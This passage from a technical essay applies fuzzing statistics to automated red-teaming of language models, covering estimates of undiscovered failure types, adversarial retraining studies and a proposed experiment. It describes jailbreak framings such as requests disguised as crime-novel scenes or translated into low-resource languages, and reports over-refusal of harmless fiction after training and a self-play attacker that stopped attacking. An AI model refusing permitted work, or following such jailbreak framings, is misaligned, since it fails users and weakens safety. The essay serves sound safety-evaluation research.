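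If the rare types are not equally likely, more than 40 may be missing. For example, 10,000 further types could exist, each with a chance of one in a billion. The whole test would expose 0.1 of them on average, so *f*₁ and *f*₂ would almost certainly stay the same. Chao therefore thought it unreasonable to give a single best estimate of the total and offered a lower bound instead.

A less extreme example is a list in which the rare types come in groups of 28, each group half as likely as the one before. This is the pattern behind the logarithmic curve in fuzzing. After 10,000 prompts, such a list also gives about 40 types seen once and 20 seen twice, but it never ends:

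| Prompts | Equally likely rare types: found (once, twice) | Halving groups: found (once, twice) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 (40, 20) | 300 (40, 20) |
| 20,000 | 325 (29, 29) | 328 (40, 20) |
| 40,000 | 338 (8, 16) | 356 (40, 20) |
| 80,000 | 340 (0, 1) | 384 (40, 20) |

After 10,000 prompts, a team can't tell from the counts whether 40 types of failure remain to be found or an unlimited number. After 20,000 prompts, the totals in the two cases are still nearly the same, though *f*₁ and *f*₂ have begun to differ.

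### The estimates on a real program

Böhme's main example is a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had turned up once and 70 twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the wait for a new path was about 142,000 inputs, or a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had turned up once and 42 twice, and the estimated wait was 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes.

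AFL's own display gave the opposite impression, because the time since the last new path was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second. That figure depends on a single event and can change by a factor of up to 10,000 within a minute, so the Good-Turing estimate is a much better guide to progress.

Chao's formula was less accurate. It implied that AFL had found 78% of all paths 12 hours into a run and 98% after 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. Measured against that total, AFL had found about 91% at 12 hours and 94% at 24 hours, so the first figure was too low and the second too high.

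### What a low estimate leaves out

Residual risk is the chance that the next input exposes an error when the testing so far has exposed none. Böhme argues that the Good-Turing estimate can serve as an upper limit on this risk, because any such error would be something new and so can't be more probable than seeing something new. Suppose that none of the 300 failure types in the example involves help with biological weapons. The chance that the next prompt obtains such help is then at most about 0.4%, provided the judge would recognise it.

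The estimate doesn't account for how harmful each type of failure is. It gives the same weight to a mildly rude reply and to working instructions for a weapon, so the 40 missing types could be trivial or could include the worst failures.

The estimate also covers only what the generator can produce. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch insects smaller than its mesh. If a generator writes only English prompts, the estimate could fall to zero while every attack in Amharic still works. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly limits residual risk to attackers who have similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. People who attack a public chatbot may have more resources or a more efficient fuzzer.

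The number of inputs tested also limits how small a risk can be estimated. Böhme imagines a client who wants a risk below one in 100 million. AFL generated more than 100 million inputs in a day, so an estimate that low is at least possible. With 10,000 prompts, the smallest estimate above zero is one in 10,000, and an estimate of zero would only mean that the risk is too small for 10,000 prompts to detect. If a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day, even a risk of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

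### Feedback changes the odds

Both formulas assume that each type keeps the same probability throughout the test. Coverage feedback violates this assumption because each stored seed, like "bood" in the toy program, changes those probabilities. The resulting distortion in the estimates is called adaptive bias.

In the libjpeg-turbo run, for example, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and a standard formula for extrapolating from *f*₁ predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had found seeds that opened up new code. Later predictions were much better. At ten hours, the forecast for 15 hours was 96.7%, which was correct to one decimal place. Böhme argued that adaptive bias should fade in this way, because a fuzzer that rarely finds new seeds rarely changes its odds of reaching each part of the program.

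In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk remaining in a guided campaign. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk that low. They proposed two new classes of estimators that account for the odds of a discovery changing during a campaign.

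Liyanage, Lee and colleagues corrected for the bias differently in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024). They shuffled the time intervals within stretches of a campaign where the odds change little, so that the data resembled data from blackbox fuzzing. They then estimated the discovery rate from each shuffled stretch, fitted a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales, and extended it into the future. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with a standard method from ecology. The method predicts how fast discoveries will come but doesn't estimate how many remain.

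The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high when one input exercises many units at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program in which the 100th input is the first to enter a large, rarely used region. The number of units seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and *f*₁/*n* becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that exercise at least one unit seen only once. Three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate becomes 3%.

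On real programs, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth of Good-Turing's, and a tester using it to decide when to stop would waste about a seventh as much time. It would also matter for sparse autoencoder features, since a single prompt on an unusual subject can activate many features that no other prompt has activated. Feedback lowers the Good-Turing estimate and clustered units raise it, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

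### False peaks

Liyanage and colleagues, whose week-long runs showed coverage still rising on a logarithmic scale, also tested whether seven estimators could predict where it would stop. They named the typical error after the false peaks that climbers mistake for a summit: the fuzzer reached the predicted maximum and kept going. The figures for FFmpeg are averages over 30 runs:

| Running time | Code blocks covered | Lowest of the seven estimates | Highest of the seven estimates |
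|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13,900 | 13,943 | 13,992 |
| 3 hours | 15,087 | 15,133 | 16,012 |
| 1 day | 15,296 | 15,362 | 17,237 |
| 1 week | 22,555 | 22,685 | 75,424 |

After 15 minutes, the estimates of how many blocks remained were all below 100, but the fuzzer went on to cover more than 8,000. The estimators all use the same counts of rare units, so they tend to fail together, and agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right.

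For gif2png, a smaller program, all seven estimators put the total after one day at 486 blocks, exactly the number already covered, but a week of fuzzing covered 506. When no unit has turned up exactly once, the formulas add nothing to the current count, so a fuzzer that is merely stuck can appear to have found everything.

The estimates weren't always too low. For jasper, an image tool, Chao's formula estimated 11,213 blocks after 15 minutes of fuzzing and 4,517 after a day. The fuzzer covered 4,584 in a week.

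Adaptive bias can't explain all of this error. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated blackbox campaigns by drawing blocks at random according to how often the real runs had hit them. The odds in these simulations were fixed and the total was known, yet the early estimates were badly wrong. The best estimates came from the jackknife, whose simplest version adds *f*₁ to the number of units found. The jackknife estimates came within 3% of the total in the last one or two tenfold increases in running time. If a fuzzer needs 30 days to cover everything, the estimate becomes reliable after about three. But a tester on day three doesn't know that the campaign will take 30 days, and can't tell from the estimate whether it is reliable yet.

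These results also weaken Böhme's original evaluation, which found the estimators reasonably accurate on six programs but treated each program as fully explored at the end of its run.

### Does *f*₁ = *f*₂ mark a safe point?

Liyanage proposed in a doctoral thesis that feedback has little influence left once the number of types seen twice catches up with the number seen once, *f*₁. Liyanage also proposed that no more than *f*₁ types remain undiscovered from then on.

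The proposal works when all types are equally likely, which is the only case with a proof. In the example with 300 failure types, equally likely types give *f*₁ = *f*₂ = 29 at 20,000 prompts, with about 15 types still missing. With halving groups, *f*₁ stays at twice *f*₂, so the two counts never become equal. Equal counts would therefore be some evidence that few types remain undiscovered. But they can't rule out a separate set of much rarer types, such as 10,000 with a chance of one in a billion each, because these would affect neither count.

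In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, a registered report from February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues describe how they will test the proposal. A registered report fixes the method before the experiments take place, and this one contains no results. They plan to run AFL++ with and without feedback from the same seeds, 30 times per program, for one week or at most two. If feedback no longer matters at *f*₁ = *f*₂, both versions should give similar estimates of reachable coverage. Since both estimates could be wrong in the same way, they will also generate ten artificial programs whose reachable coverage they know in advance.

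An earlier registered report, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025), proposes a check that takes less work. Fuzzing studies usually record coverage once per time interval, say every 15 minutes, and count the intervals in which each unit appears. Switching to 60-minute intervals should leave the estimated total roughly unchanged. A large change would be a good reason to discard the estimate, though a stable estimate could still be wrong. A safety team could run the same check by comparing estimates from batches of 10 and 40 prompts.

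### When to stop

The usual stopping rule sets a threshold for the estimated discovery probability or the rate of discovery. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. A safety team might stop when finding a new failure type takes more than 1,000 prompts. With the equally likely list, it would stop after about 24,000 prompts, with ten types undiscovered. With the halving groups, it would stop after about 40,000 prompts, and each further doubling of the number of prompts would expose 28 more types. The rule sensibly limits testing in both cases, but it doesn't show that few types remain undiscovered.

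A threshold can also end a search during a plateau. On two of the small programs that Liyanage and colleagues tested, coverage stayed flat while the number of inputs grew tenfold or a hundredfold, then suddenly rose again. The estimates were too low throughout the plateau.

A team that recalculates *f*₁/*n* after every batch and stops the first time it falls below the threshold will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Calculating it again on a fresh batch before stopping would avoid this.

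Even a correct decision to stop applies only to the current generator and seeds.

### The answer depends on what counts as one type

A fuzzer's instrumentation shows whether two inputs took the same path, but a safety team has to decide whether two unsafe replies are the same failure, usually by having a program cluster similar texts. The estimates depend heavily on how finely the program divides the texts.

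In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on prompt instructions, not safety failures. They had a language model suggest short instructions that might improve a prompt, in three runs of 60 suggestions for each of five benchmarks. They then estimated how many different instructions existed, counting two suggestions as the same if they had enough words in common. For example, "no filler words" and "cut filler" share one of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.25.

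When the required overlap was 0.5, nearly every suggestion counted as its own type, and the Good-Turing estimate stayed close to 1, as it would if the supply of new types were endless. Lowering the required overlap to 0.25 gave estimated totals between about 191 and 550 for the same suggestions, depending on the benchmark. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether new types run out depends on the clustering, not on the task.

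The same thing happens to the 10,000 prompts in our example. Suppose that 2,000 of them drew unsafe replies, and that the team clusters these replies in four ways:

| Clustering | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new type | Types remaining, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Original | 300 | 40 | 20 | 0.4% | 40 |
| Finer | 1,200 | 800 | 160 | 8% | 2,000 |
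| Every reply separate | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 20% | about 2 million |

The model and its replies are the same in every row, but with the finer clustering, the next discovery takes 12 or 13 prompts instead of 250, and the team has found at most 38% of the types instead of 88%. In the last row, the chance of a new type is the share of prompts that get an unsafe reply. (When *f*₂ is zero, Chao's formula uses *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2.)

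The most useful clustering for safety training would probably group failures that a single repair fixes. A team could test a cluster by fine-tuning the model on half of the cluster's prompts and checking whether the other half still cause failures. If they do, the cluster contains more than one defect.

The estimate also depends on which model writes the suggestions and which runs are included. For one of the benchmarks, Spangher and colleagues estimated 337 instructions when a small model wrote the suggestions and 1,061 when a leading model did. Leaving out one of the three runs changed the estimate of 337 to between 159 and 498, depending on the run. Part of the problem is that the model wrote its suggestions in batches, so they weren't independent. A generator that sees its earlier prompts may avoid repeating them, which would inflate *f*₁. For these estimates, it is better to have the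 generator write each prompt without seeing the earlier ones.

They also found that, on four of five benchmarks, instructions seen only once improved prompts more than those seen three or more times. If failures behave similarly, a team can't assume that the types it hasn't found yet are the least important.

The judge's errors distort the count of rare types most, because a false alarm is likely to look like a new kind of failure. If the judge wrongly flags just 20 of the 8,000 safe replies in our example, and each looks like a separate type, half of the 40 types seen once aren't real. Removing them lowers the estimated chance of finding a new type from 0.4% to 0.2%, and the estimated minimum number of undiscovered types from 40 to 10. People can check all 40 replies in an afternoon, so it makes sense to do this before calculating either estimate.

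### Retraining restarts the count

Fine-tuning changes how likely each failure type is, so counts from before and after it describe two different models.

Suppose the team fine-tunes the target after its 10,000 prompts, then runs 1,000 more and finds ten new types, each exposed by one prompt. If it pools all the counts, *f*₁/*n* is 50/11,000, or about 0.45%, and little seems to have changed. The new prompts alone give 10/1,000, or 1%. Only the second figure describes the current model, and it comes from a much smaller sample. The team can still use the old prompts to check whether earlier repairs have held, but it has to restart *f*₁, *f*₂ and *n* from zero.

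Training the generator also changes the odds. Once a generator sets nearly every prompt in a crime novel, it rarely finds new types of failure, and *f*₁/*n* falls towards zero. The estimate would be correct for that generator, but its low value would reflect the generator's repetitiveness rather than the target's safety.

### A sample kept apart from the search

A team could avoid much of this by keeping some prompts out of the search altogether. This is an inference from the statistics, and none of these studies tests it on a language model:

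1. Before the first round, the team draws 3,000 prompts at random from a source that it won't change, such as a generator with frozen weights. It never trains on these prompts or uses them as seeds.
2. After each round, it runs them on the newly trained target and has the judge label the replies.
3. It sorts the failures by the same clustering rule every time and counts the prompts that expose types missing from the guided search's list.

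If 12 of the 3,000 prompts expose a missing type, the chance that a prompt from this source does so is about 0.4%. This measures the chance directly, so it doesn't assume that the guided search had fixed odds. If no prompt exposes a missing type, the team can be about 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1%, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Using the same prompts in every round also makes the rounds easier to compare, but the team needs a new sample once the results start to influence the training.

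The overlap gives a second estimate of the total. Suppose the sample exposes 50 failure types and the guided search had already found 45 of them, or 90%. If the 300 types found by the search are also 90% of all types, the total is about 333. The real number is probably higher, since both methods find the easy types first.

The sample misses any kind of prompt that its source never produces. If the frozen generator never writes acrostics, none of the 3,000 prompts can reveal that acrostics cause failures. Separate samples from a second generator and from real users' prompts would cover more kinds of prompt, and comparing them would show which source still exposes failures that the guided search has missed.

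## Does higher coverage lead to more failures found and a safer model?

Coverage-guided data can make a model safer only if higher coverage exposes more failures and training on those failures improves the model's replies to prompts it wasn't trained on. Software researchers have studied for decades how coverage relates to bugs. The training step has no close equivalent in their work, because programmers fix a program by editing its code.

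### Coverage and bugs in software

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs. Each fuzzer ran 20 times per program for 23 hours at a time, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers removed duplicates by hand, leaving 235.

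Coverage and bugs rose together during a run. On the 17 programs in which the fuzzers found any bugs, the rank correlation averaged 0.91. But neither count can fall as a run goes on, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the fuzzer with more coverage finds more bugs. Here is an invented example:

| | Coverage after 1, 2 and 3 hours | Bugs after 1, 2 and 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer A | 100, 110, 120 | 1, 2, 3 |
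| Fuzzer B | 105, 115, 130 | 0, 1, 2 |

Coverage and bugs found correlate perfectly for each fuzzer, yet B always has more coverage and fewer bugs. Böhme et al. therefore also ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by coverage and once by bugs. The two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage usually found fewer bugs on 10% to 20% of the programs.

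In *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, suspected that the bug counts were partly to blame. They randomly split the programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and averaged the agreement between the two rankings over up to 10,000 splits. They used the 2022 data, which came from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, a set of programs into which researchers had put back 138 known bugs.

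| Ranking on one half, ranking on the other | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs, bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage, bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted the bug ranking better than another bug count did. Bugs are so rare that the fuzzer ranked first on one half of the data often came fourth to sixth on the other. A standard formula from test theory can be used to estimate roughly how much this noise matters. If coverage and bug counts reflected exactly the same ability, noise would limit their agreement to about √(0.843 × 0.373) = 0.56 on FuzzBench and √(0.782 × 0.603) = 0.69 on Magma. The measured values are 0.63 and 0.61, so noise could account for all of the disagreement on FuzzBench and much of it on Magma.

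This supports the use of edge coverage, but it doesn't carry over to neurons, features or grid cells, whose link to failures is much less well established. A safety team could run the same check by splitting its harm categories into two halves, then ranking several generators by coverage on one half and by distinct failure types on the other. If coverage predicted the failure ranking no better than chance, the team would have little reason to measure it.

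### Test sets of the same size

A larger test set usually covers more and finds more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found can be correlated just because both depend on size. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using 31,000 test suites for five Java programs. They drew each suite at random from the developers' own tests, making 1,000 suites of each size. They then measured what share of artificial faults, which were small edits such as a changed constant, each suite detected.

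When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored test suite size, they found rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between coverage and the share of faults detected. Among suites of equal size, the correlation dropped to almost zero for the program Joda Time and to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. Finer kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but is a poor target.

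Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this approach with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They object that developers don't build test suites by drawing a fixed number of tests at random. Developers add tests because the existing ones miss something, often because they want more coverage, so holding size constant can remove part of the effect under study.

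They also point out that the correlation between coverage and fault detection can be low even when the relationship is strong. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a fault. A random tenth of the tests has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.9²³) of including at least one of the 23. Since nearly every suite of that size detects the fault, detection varies little between suites, and its correlation with coverage can't exceed 0.56 even if the relationship is as strong as possible. This limit arises when a study records only whether a suite detects one particular fault. It applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many faults that each suite detected.

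Chen and colleagues then tested coverage in a more realistic way on 231 real faults. They went through the available tests in random order and kept only those that covered something new. These suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. But when they took suites that detected a fault and kept only the tests needed for full coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer detected it. Coverage is evidently a better reason to add a test than to delete one. A safety team should likewise be wary of discarding failing prompts only because they add no coverage.

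Comparisons of training data need the same care. The *PIPETTE* collection was larger than the collections it was compared with, so some of its advantage may have come from size. *Less is Enough* avoided this problem by holding the number of examples constant. But comparing equal numbers of examples can hide a real advantage if one method finds more failures with the same compute. Chen and colleagues recommend giving each method the same effort. The best solution is to give every method the same compute, then train one model on everything the method collects and another on a random sample whose size is the same for every method.

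### How fine-tuning differs from a bug fix

When a program crashes because it doesn't check a file's length, a programmer adds the check. The fix usually removes one defect, and anyone can see which lines changed. Fine-tuning a language model adjusts weights that it also uses for many other tasks, so the effects are harder to confine or predict.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 500 jailbreaks that present a request for bomb instructions as a scene in a crime novel. The model may learn to refuse such instructions in any disguise, which is a better result than a software bug fix. Or it may learn only to refuse requests that mention crime novels. Then the same request still works as a scene in a school play, and the model refuses real novelists who want help with their books. The training may also weaken a refusal that used to work, for example in another language. Several of these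 effects can occur at once.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, found a mixture of this kind. They trained a prompt generator by reinforcement learning without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the prompts that worked. They tested the retrained Llama with five attack methods not used in its training, and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its harmful content was, with refusals scoring 0.

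The average score was 43.2% lower than the original model's after one round, 66.1% lower after two, and 76.0% lower after three. The second round removed 40% of the remaining harm and the third removed 29%, so returns were already diminishing.

A model trained in the same way on one fixed family of attacks didn't generalise to the five unseen methods. This suggests that varied training prompts matter. However, the generator was rewarded for getting past refusals while keeping the harmful intent, not for coverage, so the result doesn't show that coverage feedback is the way to get that variety.

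The first round also had costs:

- Harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Guarani worked better than before on one of the two test sets. The average score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which is still low.
- The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.
- The model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but these came from the same collection as its harmless training examples. It refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest, many of which merely sound dangerous, and the increase was concentrated in fiction and role play.

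That last pattern is consistent with what generators trained to produce successful attacks tend to write. If most of the attacks in the training data are set in novels, a model can reduce its failures by refusing requests for fiction.

### Generalisation to unseen attacks

In the most extensive recent test, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*ReSI*, 2026) attacked four models with three automated methods and trained the models on the failures in repeated rounds. In each round, an automated research system searched for the best combination of attacks, training method and data.

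They then used X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over a conversation and wasn't used in training. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. On individual trained models it ranged from 16.98% to 43.40%, compared with 56.69% on GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading models they tested. This is strong evidence that repeated training can generalise, though nearly a third of the attacks still worked. Because the system also chose the training method and the data mixture, the result doesn't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

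Generalisation can also vary widely between kinds of unseen attack. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama3-8B on 2,000 generated prompts greatly improved the model on prompts in the same style. Attack success fell by 25.2% on one unfamiliar set, ReNe, but changed little on another, CodeC. Testing only on prompts in the training style would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

### Forgetting and over-refusal from round to round

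A later round of training can undo the safety gains of an earlier one, because examples of new attacks don't specifically teach the model to keep refusing old ones. A common remedy is replay, which mixes earlier safety examples into the new training data. *ReSI* can combine new failures, replayed examples and general tasks such as mathematics, and it searches for suitable proportions.

It also checks each new version at the end of a round, and replaces the old one only if the new one is safer, still follows instructions well enough and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The limits are relative to the original model, which keeps small declines from adding up over many rounds. If each version could instead refuse 2 percentage points more harmless requests than the one before, the total increase could reach 20 points after ten rounds without any version failing the check.

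*RvB* (2026) tested for forgetting by running each round's attacks against later versions of a guardrail, a filter that intercepts harmful prompts. The guardrail stopped none of the attacks in the initial rounds and 45% by the last. Later versions also did better against the attacks from earlier rounds, and wrongly blocked few harmless prompts throughout. The result is encouraging, but it may be easier to add defences to a separate filter without losing old ones than to do the same by changing a model's weights.

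Replaying old failures can't reveal every kind of damage. The original model handled most of the translated requests in *CHASE* safely, so few of them would appear in a list of its past failures. To notice that these requests had started to work, a team also needs to retest prompts that the model used to handle safely. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which uses the *ReSI* loop, collects new attacks for every version of the model, partly to catch vulnerabilities that earlier updates introduced.

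### Why success against the training generator is weak evidence

Suppose a model has ten failure types. Generator A can trigger types 1 to 6, and generator B can trigger types 4 to 9. A developer searches with A and fixes every failure found. A's success rate drops to zero, but B can still trigger types 7, 8 and 9, and only some other method would reveal type 10. Software testers similarly find new bugs when they switch to a second fuzzer.

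Old prompts from the training generator are the weakest test. The model fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming prompts resisted nearly all of them but did much worse against a new search. Running the generator again is therefore better, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the model:

| Model | Attack success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
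| Granite | 100% | 33.7% to 75.9% |
| Qwen | 48.67% to 90.67% | 8% to 31.33% |
| Llama | not given here | 0 to 3 points lower |

On Llama, the generator still succeeded almost as often after training, but it needed two to four times as many queries. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

A falling success rate can also mean that the generator has got worse. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes training one model to play both attacker and defender. In one Llama run, the attacker had begun refusing to write attacks by step 200. Anyone looking only at successful attacks could have mistaken this for a stronger defence.

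The measured success rate also depends on how strong the attacker is. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) also trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The untrained attacker's success rate on held-out prompts fell from 17.0% against the original Qwen model to 7.7% against the trained defender. But the trained attacker succeeded 29.0% of the time against the original model, so a better attacker may succeed against the defender more often than 7.7% of the time.

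Benchmarks made from known failures have a similar bias. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman warn that a fuzzer looks better than it is if it helped find the bugs in the benchmark, and that developers may unknowingly tune a fuzzer to those bugs. They suggest using one set of programs during development and another for the final evaluation. For a safety team, this means keeping at least one generator out of development.

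### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing comparison of success, novelty and coverage rewards should also include random selection, and should test the trained models with independent attacks. It could work as follows:

1. Every run has the same starting point and compute budget, and differs only in how it chooses which prompts to keep and build on: at random, by success, by novelty or by new coverage.
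2. The target trains on an equal number of failing prompts from each method, with the same training recipe and the same harmless examples. In a second version of the experiment, it trains on everything the method found.
3. The new target enters the next round, for at least five rounds.
4. After each round, the researchers test the target with prompts and attackers that never influence the training.

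Comparing methods requires several rounds because the early leader may not stay ahead. When fuzzers were ranked by the number of bugs they found, the rankings after one hour agreed only moderately with those after 23 hours. Five rounds is a reasonable minimum, since prompt variety levelled off only after five rounds in the experiment by Yun and colleagues.

A fifth method that rewards coverage of randomly chosen features would be a useful control. In *Less is Enough*, writing data for random features produced about half of the improvement. Without this control, a good result for coverage might only show that almost any source of varied topics helps.

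The held-out generator should work differently from the training generator. If the training generator rewrites single prompts, for example, the held-out one could attack over a whole conversation. It should start from scratch against each trained model with a fixed number of attempts, and the researchers should record how many attempts each success takes. Human testers should get equal time with each model without knowing which data it was trained on. They may try things that neither generator can produce, and they can check a sample of the judge's labels.

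The harmless requests should resemble the attacks. For every jailbreak framed as part of a novel, the test should include a harmless request for help with a novel. Researchers should then compare models that refuse similar shares of these harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. They should also retest old failures and prompts that the original model handled safely.

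The experiment also needs enough test prompts and enough separate runs. With about 200 prompts per model, as *Qwen-Scope* seems to have used, the standard error of the difference between attack success rates of 20% and 24% is:

√(2 × 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) ≈ 4.1 percentage points

A 4-point difference is thus no larger than its standard error. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,700 prompts per model.

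Testing a trained model on more prompts measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show whether another run of the same method would produce a similar model. If attack success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, then with ten runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 5 × √(2/10), or 2.2 points. The experiment could then reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman recommend at least ten runs per fuzzer and program, and preferably 20.

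Running four methods ten times each, with five rounds per run, would take 200 rounds of generation and training for a single target model. Researchers could start with small open models, but they would need more than one because Granite, Qwen and Llama responded so differently to the same procedure.

The experiment would test whether coverage feedback finds more failures and whether training on them makes a model safer. If coverage-guided runs found more failure types but their models were no better at resisting held-out attacks, the models would have learned little from the additional types that they didn't learn from the other data. If the models were better only when they trained on everything the method found, the benefit would probably come from having more data. The evidence for coverage feedback would be strongest if its models resisted held-out attacks better with training sets of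 equal size and no more over-refusal.
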